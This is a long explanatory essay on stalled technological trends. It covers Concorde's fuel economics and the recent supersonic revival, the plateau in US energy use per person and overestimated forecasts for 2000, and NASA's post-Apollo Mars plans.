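Concorde and the 747-400 burn nearly the same amount of fuel per kilometre, but the 747-400 carries four times as many people, so Concorde uses about 3.9 times as much fuel per seat-kilometre. The ratio falls to about 3.4 if Concorde is compared with an early 747, which was lighter but had only 366 seats and engines that used perhaps 10 percent more fuel for the same thrust.

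Concorde used more fuel per seat than the 747 because it had a lower lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) and weighed more per seat. Its engines burned twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, but it flew more than twice as fast, so its ratio of speed to specific fuel consumption (V/c) was about 20 percent better. Its low L/D more than cancelled this advantage, and it needed about 2.2 times as much fuel for each tonne landed. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from weight, since Concorde landed with about 1,000 kilograms of aircraft, passengers and reserves per seat, compared with 565 for the 747.

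These figures make Concorde look better than it was, because the equation covers only steady cruising. It leaves out the climb and the acceleration through Mach 1, for which Concorde's pilots had to use afterburners, devices that burn extra fuel in the exhaust.

The exponential also explains why Concorde never served the Pacific, where passengers would have saved the most time. To fly the 8,800 kilometres from Los Angeles to Tokyo, the same Concorde would need fuel weighing almost as much as the plane itself at landing. It would have to take off at nearly 200 tonnes, above its maximum of 185.

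### Fuel prices, sonic booms and cheap seats

The cost of fuel alone did not stop the supersonic airliner, at least at first. On the figures above, Concorde burns about 400 kilograms more fuel per seat than a 747 on an Atlantic crossing, or about 130 US gallons. American airlines paid around 12 cents a gallon at the beginning of 1973, so the extra fuel would have cost about $16 a seat. After the two oil shocks of the 1970s, they paid about a dollar a gallon, which raised the extra cost to more than $130 a seat. Congress had stopped the American supersonic programme before then, but the oil shocks made it much harder to revive.

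Congress voted to stop funding the SST in March 1971, after the government had spent around a billion dollars on it. The National Research Council gives three reasons for the cancellation: doubts about whether the aircraft would be profitable, concerns about its environmental effects, and inadequate technology. The limit was political, since two prototypes would have been built if a few members had voted the other way. But Congress could not have made airlines buy the production aircraft, and Boeing was unwilling to risk its own money to find out whether they would.

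Much of the environmental objection was to the sonic boom. An aircraft trails shock waves for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it breaks the sound barrier, so everyone in a strip dozens of miles wide beneath its path hears a boom as it passes. In 1964 the FAA arranged about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. At the end, 27 percent of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

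Many countries, including the United States in 1973, banned civil supersonic flight over their territory. According to the council, some people in the SST programme had believed that the public might accept a boom that suddenly raised air pressure by about 1 pound per square foot. The council doubted this in 1992, and Concorde's boom was about twice as strong. A supersonic airliner could slow down over land, but it would then be no faster than its rivals and would still have the weight and shape that supersonic flight requires.

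Fares were limited most by what passengers would pay for speed. The council estimated that, by halving a flight of 13 or 14 hours, a new supersonic airliner could capture about 300 billion seat-miles of long-haul traffic a year with fares 10 percent above normal, but only about 200 billion with a premium of more than 20 percent. To attract people on discount tickets, who made up about 40 percent of the market, the premium could be no more than 5 to 10 percent. On a $1,000 ticket, that is at most $100 for nearly seven hours saved, or about $15 an hour. These estimates were for a hypothetical aircraft, but Concorde's traffic was broadly consistent with them. Few people paid its very high fares, and the two airlines needed only fourteen aircraft to carry them.

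### Did regulation stop the trend?

In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic argues that governments caused the stall. The Colorado company has an interest in the question because it is developing a supersonic airliner. In its account, governments first commissioned large supersonic aircraft for Cold War prestige, before the technology could make them efficient. The US ban on supersonic flight over land then removed the natural starting point for a second attempt, a small business jet for customers who would pay more to save time. By Boom's count, business jets fly 75 percent of their miles over land.

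The dates fit poorly with the claim that the ban was the main cause. Airliner speed levelled off with the 707 in 1958, fifteen years before the ban. Congress cancelled the SST two years before the ban, and Pan American and TWA gave up Concorde two months before the FAA issued the final rule.

Defenders of the regulatory explanation can reasonably reply that speed had always risen in steps, and that an envelope curve looks flat between steps when viewed over a short period. The next step was under way within a few years of the 707, and the ban arrived just as that step was due. Airlines could also anticipate the ban because the FAA had proposed it in 1970, so the dates of the cancellations don't show that the ban had no influence on them.

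The ban on supersonic flight over land does not easily explain why so few supersonic airliners flew over the oceans. The FAA's forecast of 500 sales already assumed that nobody would fly supersonically over land, and Concorde was free to cross the Atlantic for 27 years. Boom claims a market for more than 1,000 small supersonic airliners even with the ban in place. If that is right, the ban alone cannot have prevented such aircraft. Boom says they were delayed because the technology was not ready.

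Two subsonic airliners give a cleaner test, because no law blocked them. The Convair 990 of 1962 could cruise at up to about 540 knots, slightly faster than the 707. Convair sold 37 and lost a lot of money, although the aircraft was also late and missed some of its performance guarantees. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, designed to fly just below the speed of sound and cut travel times by around 15 to 20 percent. Airlines asked for lower costs instead. Boeing dropped the project at the end of 2002 and used much of the technology in the 787, which flies at Mach 0.85 and burns about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. Airlines have ordered more than 2,000 787s.

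Boom also suspects that the ban was protectionism aimed at Concorde, because a government worried about noise would have limited noise instead of speed. But when the FAA first proposed the ban, the US government was still paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner that the ban would also have covered. Protectionism is a more plausible explanation for keeping a speed limit for half a century, while designers learned to make sonic booms quieter.

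The regulatory explanation is much more convincing for business jets. Their buyers do pay for speed, and manufacturers have responded by edging towards Mach 1. Bombardier's Global 8000, which entered service in December 2025, has a top speed of Mach 0.95. A supersonic model would have needed customers willing to pay for its fuel and development, so it is plausible but not certain that one would have appeared without the ban. Such a jet might have led to better engines and eventually to a small airliner, so the ban may well have delayed a successor, but it was economics that kept ordinary airliners at 500 knots.

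### Cheaper travel at the same speed

Engineers kept improving aircraft after 1960, but for goals other than speed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that new jets in 2014 burned about 45 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre than new jets in 1968. After inflation, American travellers paid roughly half as much per mile in the 2010s as in the late 1970s, when Congress removed most controls on fares. Baggage fees and tighter seating offset part of the saving. Competition caused much of the fall in fares, so fares measure technology less directly than fuel consumption does.

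Larger aircraft gave airlines the productivity gains they had once expected from faster ones. A Boeing 747 with 490 seats flying at 580 miles per hour produces 284,000 seat-miles an hour. Concorde flew more than twice as fast but had only 100 seats, so it produced about 134,000.

Public priorities had changed too. In August 1972, a DoD-NASA-DOT report listed the government's urgent research needs in civil aviation as noise, congestion and short-haul service to places with few passengers. It placed a possible "advanced supersonic transport" further down, among other long-haul problems. Measuring aviation only by cruising speed would suggest that progress ended in 1958, and would miss that flying soon became affordable to most people in rich countries.

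### The revival of 2025 and 2026

The US government is trying to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that deadline and published its proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), on 2 July 2026. An operator would have to show that its aircraft's boom raises the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). That is about one-eighteenth of the pressure rise from Concorde's boom.

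RTTNews' *FAA Sets Noise-based Certification Standard For Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA promised a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, and aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. Until then the 1973 ban stays in force, with exceptions for test flights. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reports that a bill to require a similar change was waiting for the Senate in July 2026.

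One way to meet the new limit is Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so a shock wave bends upward as it descends into warmer air. In still air, it turns back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. That speed is about 340 metres per second, compared with 295 at cruising height, so the highest quiet speed is about Mach 1.15, or 660 knots. This is 30 percent faster than a 747 and would save perhaps an hour between New York and Los Angeles, but wave drag is close to its worst at that speed.

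NASA is testing a different approach with the X-59, a single-seat aircraft with a very long nose, shaped to keep its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025. On 12 June 2026 it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude planned for its quiet flights, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). The team had not yet begun the next phase, in which it will measure the sound. Later, the aircraft will fly over towns to find out how much noise residents will accept. The X-59 may help remove a political limit, but it offers little help with fuel consumption.

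Boom has made the most progress towards a new supersonic airliner. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and a few weeks later flew supersonically without a boom audible on the ground. The planned airliner, Overture, would be slower than Concorde. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that it is to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class ticket. Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reports that these agreements are conditional and the deposits undisclosed. Concorde's 74 options were also conditional.

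The engine is the hardest part. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large manufacturers declined to join, so Boom is developing its own. On 21 November 2026 Boom briefly ran the engine's core for the first time, on the second attempt, and it plans to test a complete engine around mid-2027. To help pay for development, Boom intends to sell a version of the engine as a power turbine for AI data centres, although its first customer cancelled a $1.25 billion order in September.

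Boom officially plans to carry passengers in 2029. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in an interview released on 28 October that it would take longer, and Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, conceded days later that Overture might be a year or two late. Even if Boom keeps to the revised schedule, passengers will have waited more than a quarter of a century since Concorde's last flight for an aircraft about 15 percent slower.

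## Energy use per person and the forecasts for the year 2000

In 1800 the average American used energy at a rate of about 3.7 kilowatts, most of it from firewood. Use per person reached about 12 kilowatts in the 1970s and had fallen to 9.4 by 2025. These figures are for primary energy, which is measured as fuel or natural flow, before losses in power stations and engines. They are the country's total use, including factories, freight trains and offices, divided by its population. A rate of 12 kilowatts is like running twelve small electric heaters continuously for each person.

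### American energy use since 1800

*Energy Transitions in U.S. History, 1800–2019* (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020) provides the most complete series on US energy use, compiled from census returns, agency reports and company accounts. Older government figures leave out feed for draft animals, wind for ships and water for mills, and before 1850 they cover only firewood. According to *Nineteenth Century Americans Used a Lot of Energy* (2022), a blog post about the data, the fuller count raises the figures for the early 1800s by about a third. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes yearly figures going back to 1949, most recently in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

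| Year | Kilowatts per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3.7 | Suits and colleagues |
| 1865 | 3.7 | Suits and colleagues |
| 1918 | 7.5 | Suits and colleagues |
| 1950 | 7.4 | EIA |
| 1960 | 8.1 | EIA |
| 1970 | 10.8 | EIA |
| 1973 | 12 | Suits and colleagues |
| 1983 | 10.1 | EIA |
| 2000 | 11.5 | EIA |
| 2025 | 9.4 | EIA |

Suits and colleagues put the peak in 1973. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), a second post on the same blog, puts it in 1979, also at 12 kilowatts. The choice of year matters little, because use per person dipped in the early 1980s and by 2000 was back within about 5 percent of the peak. The long decline came later, and use per person fell 18 percent between 2000 and 2025.

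Americans also changed what they used energy for. In 1815 their homes burned about 2,800 watts of wood per person, five times the *total* energy use per person in the Netherlands, which was richer. Letters of the time describe freezing houses with most of the heat going up the chimney. Better stoves and furnaces cut household use to about 900 watts by the 1930s, but it later rose to around 2,000. Industrial use rose from 130 watts per person in 1800 to 4,900 in 1973, and transport use grew from 43 watts to about 3,000.

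Energy use per person in some other rich countries levelled off far below the American figure. The British and French use about half as much as Americans, according to the University of Chicago's *Energy Transitions in U.S. History*, a website that accompanies the Suits data. The UN Statistics Division's *2025 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* puts energy supply per person at 10.2 kilowatts in Canada and 31 in Iceland, where cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power has attracted aluminium smelters. So energy use per person has no physical ceiling near 12 kilowatts, and a country can be rich on half of that.

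The world average was 2.4 kilowatts per person in 2022 and is still rising. The United Nations (2026) reports that the world's total energy supply grew by 76.9 percent between 1990 and 2023. Population grew by about 52 percent, so supply per person rose by roughly a sixth, or half a percent a year. Asia accounted for almost nine-tenths of the growth in total supply. Europe's supply fell over the same years, partly because much Soviet-era industry closed.

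### The Henry Adams curve

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, made the best-known case that American energy use per person fell below its long-running trend. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018, he drew a smooth curve through the data and named it after the historian Henry Adams. Adams had observed in 1907 that the world's coal power was doubling about every ten years, or growing 7 percent a year. Hall split the 7 percent into 3 percent for population growth, 2 percent for better efficiency and 2 percent for energy use per person. On his chart, actual use per person follows the 2 percent curve until the 1970s and then goes flat. Hall blames the stall for a much wider slowdown in technology.

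*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* objects that Hall's curve is not a 2 percent exponential at all. Hall took such an exponential and moved it upward by 2.5 kilowatts:

P(t) = 2.5 + A × e^(0.02t)

Here P is energy use per person in kilowatts and A sets the height of the exponential part. Only that part grows by 2 percent a year, so the growth rate of the whole is

(dP/dt) ÷ P = 0.02 × (P − 2.5) ÷ P

This comes to 0.75 percent a year at 4 kilowatts, the nineteenth-century level, and 1.6 percent at 12 kilowatts. Hall started the vertical axis of his chart at 2 kilowatts instead of zero, which hides the constant and makes a rise from 4 to 12 look fivefold. Energy use per person only tripled between 1800 and 1973, whereas true growth of 2 percent a year would have multiplied it by about thirty.

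Nearly all of that tripling took place between 1897 and 1973, at an average of 1.4 percent a year. Growth was uneven within that period. Use per person was no higher in 1950 than in 1918, with the Depression and a world war in between. It then grew by about 1 percent a year in the 1950s and almost 3 percent a year in the 1960s, so the three-decade plateau before 1950 did not mean that growth was over.

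Hall replies that firewood shouldn't count as a source of energy. He has a point, since an open fireplace turned a lot of wood into very little warmth, and useful energy per person must have grown by much more than a factor of three. But the same reasoning applies to coal, because early steam engines and power stations wasted most of their fuel too. Even if all 2,800 watts of household wood are left out, energy use per person grew by only 1.5 percent a year, not 2, from about 0.9 kilowatts in 1800 to 12 in 1973. A series made up only of fossil fuels grows faster, because it starts from almost nothing and a family's switch from wood to coal counts as new energy. Stine introduced a similar fault into his speed curve when he switched from aeroplanes to rockets.

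The two sides disagree about how fast American energy use per person grew before 1973, but the trend broke that year by either estimate. If use had kept growing from 12 kilowatts in 1973 at the blog post's figure of 1.4 percent a year, Americans would have used about 25 kilowatts each by 2025. On Hall's curve, they would have used about 29, close to Iceland's present level.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

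In 1972 the US Department of the Interior published *United States Energy Through the Year 2000*, by Walter Dupree and James West. It was the last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973. The two men expected energy use to keep growing at 3.6 percent a year, about as fast as over the previous two decades, and arrived at 201 exajoules (EJ) for 2000. An exajoule is a billion billion joules. Actual use was about 103 EJ, according to Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-range American energy forecasts. (Published totals for 2000 range from 102 to 105 EJ, because statisticians have revised the data and changed the way they count hydropower.)

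To compare the forecast with the series per person, divide it by the population in 2000, about 282 million, and by the number of seconds in a year, about 31.56 million:

201 × 10¹⁸ joules ÷ 282 million ÷ 31.56 million ≈ 22,600 watts

That is 22.6 kilowatts per person, about twice the rate of 1970. The same calculation with 103 EJ gives 11.6 kilowatts.

The table sets this forecast beside others that used different methods. All the errors are relative to 103 EJ.

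| Forecast | Method | EJ in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | trends by sector, adjusted by judgment | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | constant growth rate | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | econometric model | 168 | +63% |
| Ford Foundation, 1979 | prices, elasticities and economic growth | 127 | +23% |
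| Resources for the Future, 1979 | sector by sector | 120 | +17% |

Forecasters had good reason to think that high numbers were safe, because their recent forecasts had been too low. Laitner, DeCanio and colleagues, in *Room for Improvement*, cite a review of forecasts from around 1960. Those forecasts typically put American energy use in 1970 at 63 EJ, but the actual figure was 72 EJ. A forecaster who corrected for this error in the early 1970s would have raised the predicted growth rate just before growth stopped.

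The 1963 study came from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. Hans Landsberg and his colleagues projected that energy use would triple between 1960 and 2000, or grow by about 2.8 percent a year. At that rate, use would have been about 81 EJ in 1980, which was almost exactly right. But the projected growth was too low before 1973 and too high afterwards, and the two errors cancelled. A reviewer in 1980 could have concluded that the method worked, although the forecast was by then rising much faster than actual use. Looking back two decades later, Landsberg wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing".

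Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, extrapolated relationships as well as totals. Energy use had risen in step with gross national product (GNP) for decades, so he projected GNP and derived energy use from it. The share of primary energy going into power stations had been growing by 2.6 percent a year, and he extended that trend to 50 percent in 2000. The actual share that year was 33 percent. At Starr's rate the share would double every 27 years and reach 100 percent in 2027, so growth had to slow before then. Craig and colleagues note that he did not consider at what point this would happen. Growth slowed early, and the share was still only 34 percent in 2019, according to the University of Chicago's figures.

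The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted nuclear power, had a stake in its 1962 forecast. The forecast extended the historical growth of electricity use and assumed that nuclear power would supply a rising share. Craig and colleagues say the agency designed the forecast to sell nuclear plants. Electricity output was then doubling about every ten years. At that pace, output would have grown about fourteenfold by 2000, but it grew only about fourfold.

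More elaborate mathematics did not help much. An econometric model estimates from past data how energy use responds to prices, incomes and other variables, then uses those estimates to forecast future use. In 1979 Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both prices were about right, yet their forecast was more than 60 percent too high. The model was based on how buyers and manufacturers had responded in the past, and those responses had changed. Craig and colleagues cite a study of electricity companies' forecasts between 1972 and 1982, which found that econometric methods did no better than extrapolation and judgment.

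Laitner and colleagues list 14 forecasts and scenarios for energy use in 2000, made between 1974 and 1977, after the first oil shock. The projections average 151 EJ. All of them are above the actual figure, including several that assumed strong measures to save energy, so even their wide range did not include the true value.

The two 1979 studies near the bottom of the table did much better, although Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, finds larger errors in the figures that make up their totals. The studies expected energy use to grow by 40 to 45 quads (quadrillion British thermal units, each 1.055 EJ) between 1976 and 2000, and it grew by 25. The Resources for the Future team overestimated industry's use by about 15 quads and underestimated transport's by 11, partly because it started from a lower figure for transport. It expected Americans to drive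 38 percent more miles in 2000 than in 1976, but they drove about 150 percent more, many of them in sport-utility vehicles.

### Why energy use stopped following output

The high forecasts were wrong mainly because energy use per dollar of output fell, and only in small part because the economy grew more slowly than expected. Energy use fell from 12,420 British thermal units (Btu) per inflation-adjusted dollar of output in 1970 to 6,860 in 2000, according to EIA. If energy use per dollar had stayed at its 1970 level, the economy of 2000 would have used about 185 EJ. Slower growth therefore explains about a sixth of the gap between Dupree and West's forecast of 201 EJ and the actual figure, and the fall in energy per dollar explains the rest.

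Energy use per dollar fell by about half a percent a year between 1950 and 1970, and by 2.4 percent a year over the next fifteen years. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters cut off supplies to the United States and other supporters of Israel, and the world price of oil jumped from $3–4 a barrel to $12–15. The Iranian revolution of 1979 brought a second jump. Americans spent 7.7 percent of national income on energy in 1970 and 13.3 percent in 1981.

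Some of the savings were temporary, such as turning down the heating or driving less. Others lasted because people replaced machines with more efficient ones. The average American car travelled 13.5 miles on a gallon in 1970 and 21.9 in 2000, so drivers covered 20 percent more miles a year on 26 percent less fuel. Congress helped by setting fuel-economy standards for new cars in 1975. Homes used 23 percent less energy for heating in the late 1990s than two decades earlier, even though there were more of them. Since energy prices were by then lower than forecast, Joskow gives much of the credit to appliance standards, energy labels and building codes.

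High prices set off the plateau in energy use per person, but they can't explain why it lasted. Oil prices collapsed in 1986. By 1998 spending on energy was only 5.8 percent of national income, less than before the embargo, and by 2000 household electricity was 16 percent cheaper than in 1970 after inflation. Energy use per person recovered from 10.1 kilowatts in 1983 to 11.2 in 1998, but that was only 4 percent more than in 1970, while output per person had grown by about 80 percent.

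Laitner and colleagues report that five American studies from the early 1980s, which took account of the oil shocks, forecast total energy use in 2000 to within about 5 percent but overestimated energy prices by as much as several hundred percent. The studies' models could produce such low energy use only if energy became extremely expensive, but engineers kept finding ways to save energy after it had become cheap again.

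Saturation is a different process, because it slows growth without any change in price or technology. Electricity use for air conditioning, for example, is

number of homes × share with air conditioning × yearly use per air-conditioned home

Total electricity use for air conditioning can grow very quickly while the share of homes that have it rises from zero towards 100 percent. Once nearly every home has it, the total can grow only if there are more homes or each home uses more. In California's Sacramento valley, modern air conditioners arrived in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s almost every household had one. The California Energy Commission, the state's planning agency, correctly concluded that this source of growth was nearly finished. Electricity use for home air conditioning hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. An exponential curve fitted to the boom years would have kept rising even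 after every home had an air conditioner. The commission could still have been wrong if people had built much larger houses or kept them much colder.

Manufacturing also shrank as a share of American output, from 22.5 percent in 1978 to 15.8 percent in 2000, and Joskow calculates that energy-intensive branches such as metals, paper, cement and glass shrank as a share of manufacturing. The 1979 Resources for the Future study had assumed that manufacturing would grow 20 percent faster than the economy. Industrial energy use per person fell from 4,900 watts in 1973 to 3,200 in 2019, according to Suits and colleagues. That drop accounts for most of the decline in national energy use per person.

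Some of that energy use moved abroad. When an American company imports steel instead of making it, the fuel used to make the steel appears in another country's statistics. Suits and colleagues mention this as one of several explanations others have offered for falling energy use in rich economies. It is a weak explanation for the stall of the 1970s, since the United States ran only small trade deficits in goods then. It is a stronger one after 2000, when imports from China grew rapidly and use per person began its long decline.

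The energy plateau looks like an economic limit at first and a demand-side limit later, judged by what would have restarted growth. When prices later fell, households that already had heating, cars and refrigerators didn't want twice as much energy. Someone who shares Hall's view can answer that energy only returned to its old price, and that nobody knows what Americans would have done with it at a tenth of that price. Iceland's smelters are some evidence that very cheap power attracts new users. But smelters move to wherever power is cheapest, so their presence in one small country is weak evidence of how much more energy the whole world would use.

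### Forecasters who expected a slowdown

Amory Lovins, a physicist and campaigner, published the most famous low forecast in 1976. His "soft path" was a scenario in which the United States used energy more efficiently and moved from fossil and nuclear fuels to renewable ones. Its figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, while nearly every other forecast was much too high. Lovins based the scenario on many engineering and economic estimates of how much energy people could save at a profit.

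Lovins's scenario was right about how much energy Americans would use in 2000 but badly wrong about the sources. He expected nuclear power to have disappeared by then, but it supplied about 8 percent of the country's primary energy. Renewables, which he expected to supply a large share, supplied about 4 percent. He also had energy use falling at the end of the century, while it grew by 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s.

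Lovins's contemporaries judged his work largely by their own politics. In a survey that Craig and colleagues describe, energy experts graded a dozen 1970s studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the quality of his analysis an E, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. Both groups considered his study among the most influential.

Like Lovins, the Institute for Energy Analysis came close, with a low case of 107 EJ that is one of the 14 forecasts in Laitner and colleagues' list. With so many forecasts, one or two were likely to come close by chance. The California Energy Commission's success is better evidence for its method, because the commission gave a reason for the slowdown that others could check by counting air conditioners. The commission also had some power over the outcome, since California wrote the results of such analyses into its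 efficiency laws, the federal government followed, and the laws helped keep demand low.

### Power stations and cancelled reactors

Electricity companies had the most to lose from a break in the trend, because a large power station took about ten years to plan and build. The Roots of Progress' *More power to you* reproduces a 1959 newspaper advertisement in which the companies boasted of doubling the country's electricity output in ten years. Output doubled roughly every decade from 1950 to 1973, then took until about 2000 to double again.

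Falling prices had encouraged much of the earlier growth. After inflation, household electricity prices fell 35 percent during the 1960s. They had been falling for decades, largely because power stations were becoming more efficient. The average station turned about 10 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity in 1920 and about a third by the early 1960s, but efficiency barely improved after that.

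The reason was heat. Most power stations boil water and use the steam to turn a turbine, and the laws of thermodynamics set a maximum efficiency for any such engine:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold ÷ T_hot

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Steam at 540 degrees Celsius (813 kelvins) and cooling water at 30 degrees (303 kelvins) give a maximum efficiency of 63 percent. Real stations lose more in the boiler, the turbine and the steam cycle, and the best reached about 40 percent. Raising the steam to 650 degrees lifts the theoretical maximum only to 67 percent, and ordinary boiler steels weaken at such temperatures. The Eddystone station near Philadelphia, which opened around 1960, was designed for steam that hot, but its operators had to run it cooler. Utilities could have bought more exotic alloys, but the fuel savings would not have covered the cost of the alloys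 and the breakdowns.

With efficiency stuck, utilities could no longer absorb higher fuel prices, and the price of household electricity rose by about 20 percent after inflation between 1970 and 1985. The eventual successor was the combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second one. This can raise efficiency above 50 percent. Joskow reports that gas turbines, many of them in such plants, made up almost all of the 150,000 megawatts of capacity that American companies completed in the five years to 2003. The 1979 studies had given this technology almost no role because they assumed that gas would be too expensive to burn in power stations.

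In the 1960s utilities expected nuclear power to keep electricity prices falling. Manufacturers and the Atomic Energy Commission promised that reactors would become cheaper with experience, and utilities subsidised some of the early orders. But costs rose. Reactors that utilities began building in the late 1960s typically cost at least twice the original estimate, even after adjusting for inflation, and later ones overran by more. Designs changed during construction as regulators tightened safety rules, and each year of delay added interest costs.

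Slower growth then removed the need for many of the plants. A utility that expects demand to grow by 7 percent a year must plan to double its capacity in ten years. If demand actually grows by 2.5 percent a year, it needs only 28 percent more capacity. For every hundred power stations it has, it will have ordered about a hundred new ones and need 28. This ignores the replacement of old stations, but it shows how an error of a few percentage points in forecast growth could make most of a decade's orders unnecessary.

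American utilities ordered about 250 reactors before orders stopped in 1978, and cancelled more than 100 of them, including every one ordered from 1974 onwards. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, after the last order, though people often blame it for the halt. The accident made the remaining projects slower and more expensive.

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, started five reactors at once because regional forecasts called for rapid growth in demand. Demand grew much more slowly than forecast, while the estimated cost of the five reactors rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The group finished only one of them. It abandoned two in 1982, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

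Total US electricity output levelled off after 2005 but has since begun to grow again. OK Energy Today's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026) lists data centres, homes and factories among the causes. Total energy use has barely risen, and according to the EIA, Americans used slightly less energy in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

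## Crewed spaceflight after Apollo

Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket flight by 1968, a space station by 1980 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. *Look* magazine's timetable at the start of 1958 put the Moon trip in the 1990s. Both forecasts, which appear in the editor's preface to Stine's essay, put the Moon trip more than twenty years too late. In January 1960 *Look* predicted that people would be in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both of these predictions were correct, although the United States had no programme to land anyone on the Moon until President Kennedy proposed one in May 1961.

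By 1969, forecasts had gone from too pessimistic to too optimistic. Francis Clauser, a scientist who advised the incoming president, Richard Nixon, believed the country could put people on Mars before 1980. George Mueller, who ran crewed spaceflight at NASA, told the National Press Club that more than 200 people would be working in space in 1979, twelve of them on their way to Mars. In 1979, no more than four people were in space at once, and none of them was American.

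Extrapolating from past distances would have supported the optimists. Yuri Gagarin reached an altitude of 327 kilometres in April 1961, and nine years later the crew of Apollo 13 passed 400,000 kilometres from Earth. The record had doubled every ten and a half months on average. At that pace, a crew would have travelled as far as Mars at its closest, about 55 million kilometres, in 1976.

Nearly all of the growth came from one jump, however. The crew of Gemini 11 set a record of about 1,370 kilometres in 1966, and Apollo 8 set the next record in 1968 by going about 275 times as far. Crews have almost nowhere to go between low orbit and the Moon, and the nearest planets are about a hundred times farther away than the Moon. The reach of crewed flight could therefore grow only in large jumps, and somebody had to decide to pay for each one.

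### The plan to land on Mars in 1982

On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, NASA presented the Space Task Group with a plan to send astronauts to Mars. Nixon had asked the group, a committee, for advice on what should follow Apollo. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, had chosen Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V Moon rocket, to present the plan. According to *Humans to Mars* (Portree, 2001), two ships carrying six people each would leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981 and reach Mars on 9 August 1982. Three of the crew would land first, and astronauts would spend 30 to 60 days on the surface. The ships would leave Mars on 28 October, swing past Venus and return to Earth orbit in August 1983, 640 days after setting out.

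Von Braun could propose such an early date because Mueller's office had already planned most of the equipment for other purposes. The living quarters would be a version of a space station module due in 1975. A reusable Space Shuttle, also due in 1975, would carry crews and supplies to orbit. Nuclear-powered rocket stages would first serve a Moon base, which Mueller scheduled for 1978. Only the Mars lander would be entirely new. The expedition therefore looked cheap, as long as NASA got the station, the Shuttle and the Moon base first.

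The Space Task Group could not agree on a single programme. Paine and Vice President Spiro Agnew, the group's chairman, wanted to send astronauts to Mars. Robert Seamans, the secretary of the Air Force, and Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wanted a much smaller programme. Robert Mayo, the budget director, suggested offering the president several options. According to Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), Paine won the job of working out the options, and his staff wrote different schedules for the same plan instead of different programmes. The group presented these schedules in its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969).

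| Programme | Station and shuttle | First Mars expedition | NASA's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | 1975 in von Braun's version | 1981 | $7–9 billion in the late 1970s, by NASA's estimate |
| Option I | decision needed in fiscal 1971 | mid-1980s | $8–10 billion in 1980 |
| Option II | 1977 | 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | 1977 | no date | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
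| Lowest | none | none | $2–3 billion |

NASA was spending about $4 billion a year when the Space Task Group rejected the fastest programme as unaffordable. The group thought a station in lunar orbit, followed by a base on the surface, was possible as early as the second half of the 1970s. The lowest-budget programme had no crewed flights after NASA had used up its Apollo equipment, because the group believed crewed flight could not continue with so little money.

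### Nixon's decisions

Agnew and Paine both recommended Option II, but Nixon chose none of the options. NASA had asked for $4.5 billion for fiscal 1971. Mayo's office offered $3.5 billion in November 1969, and the figure was down to $3.38 billion by the time the budget reached Congress in February 1970. In January 1970, Paine announced that the Saturn V production line would close for good and that NASA would not fly Apollo 20. The agency cancelled two more landings that September.

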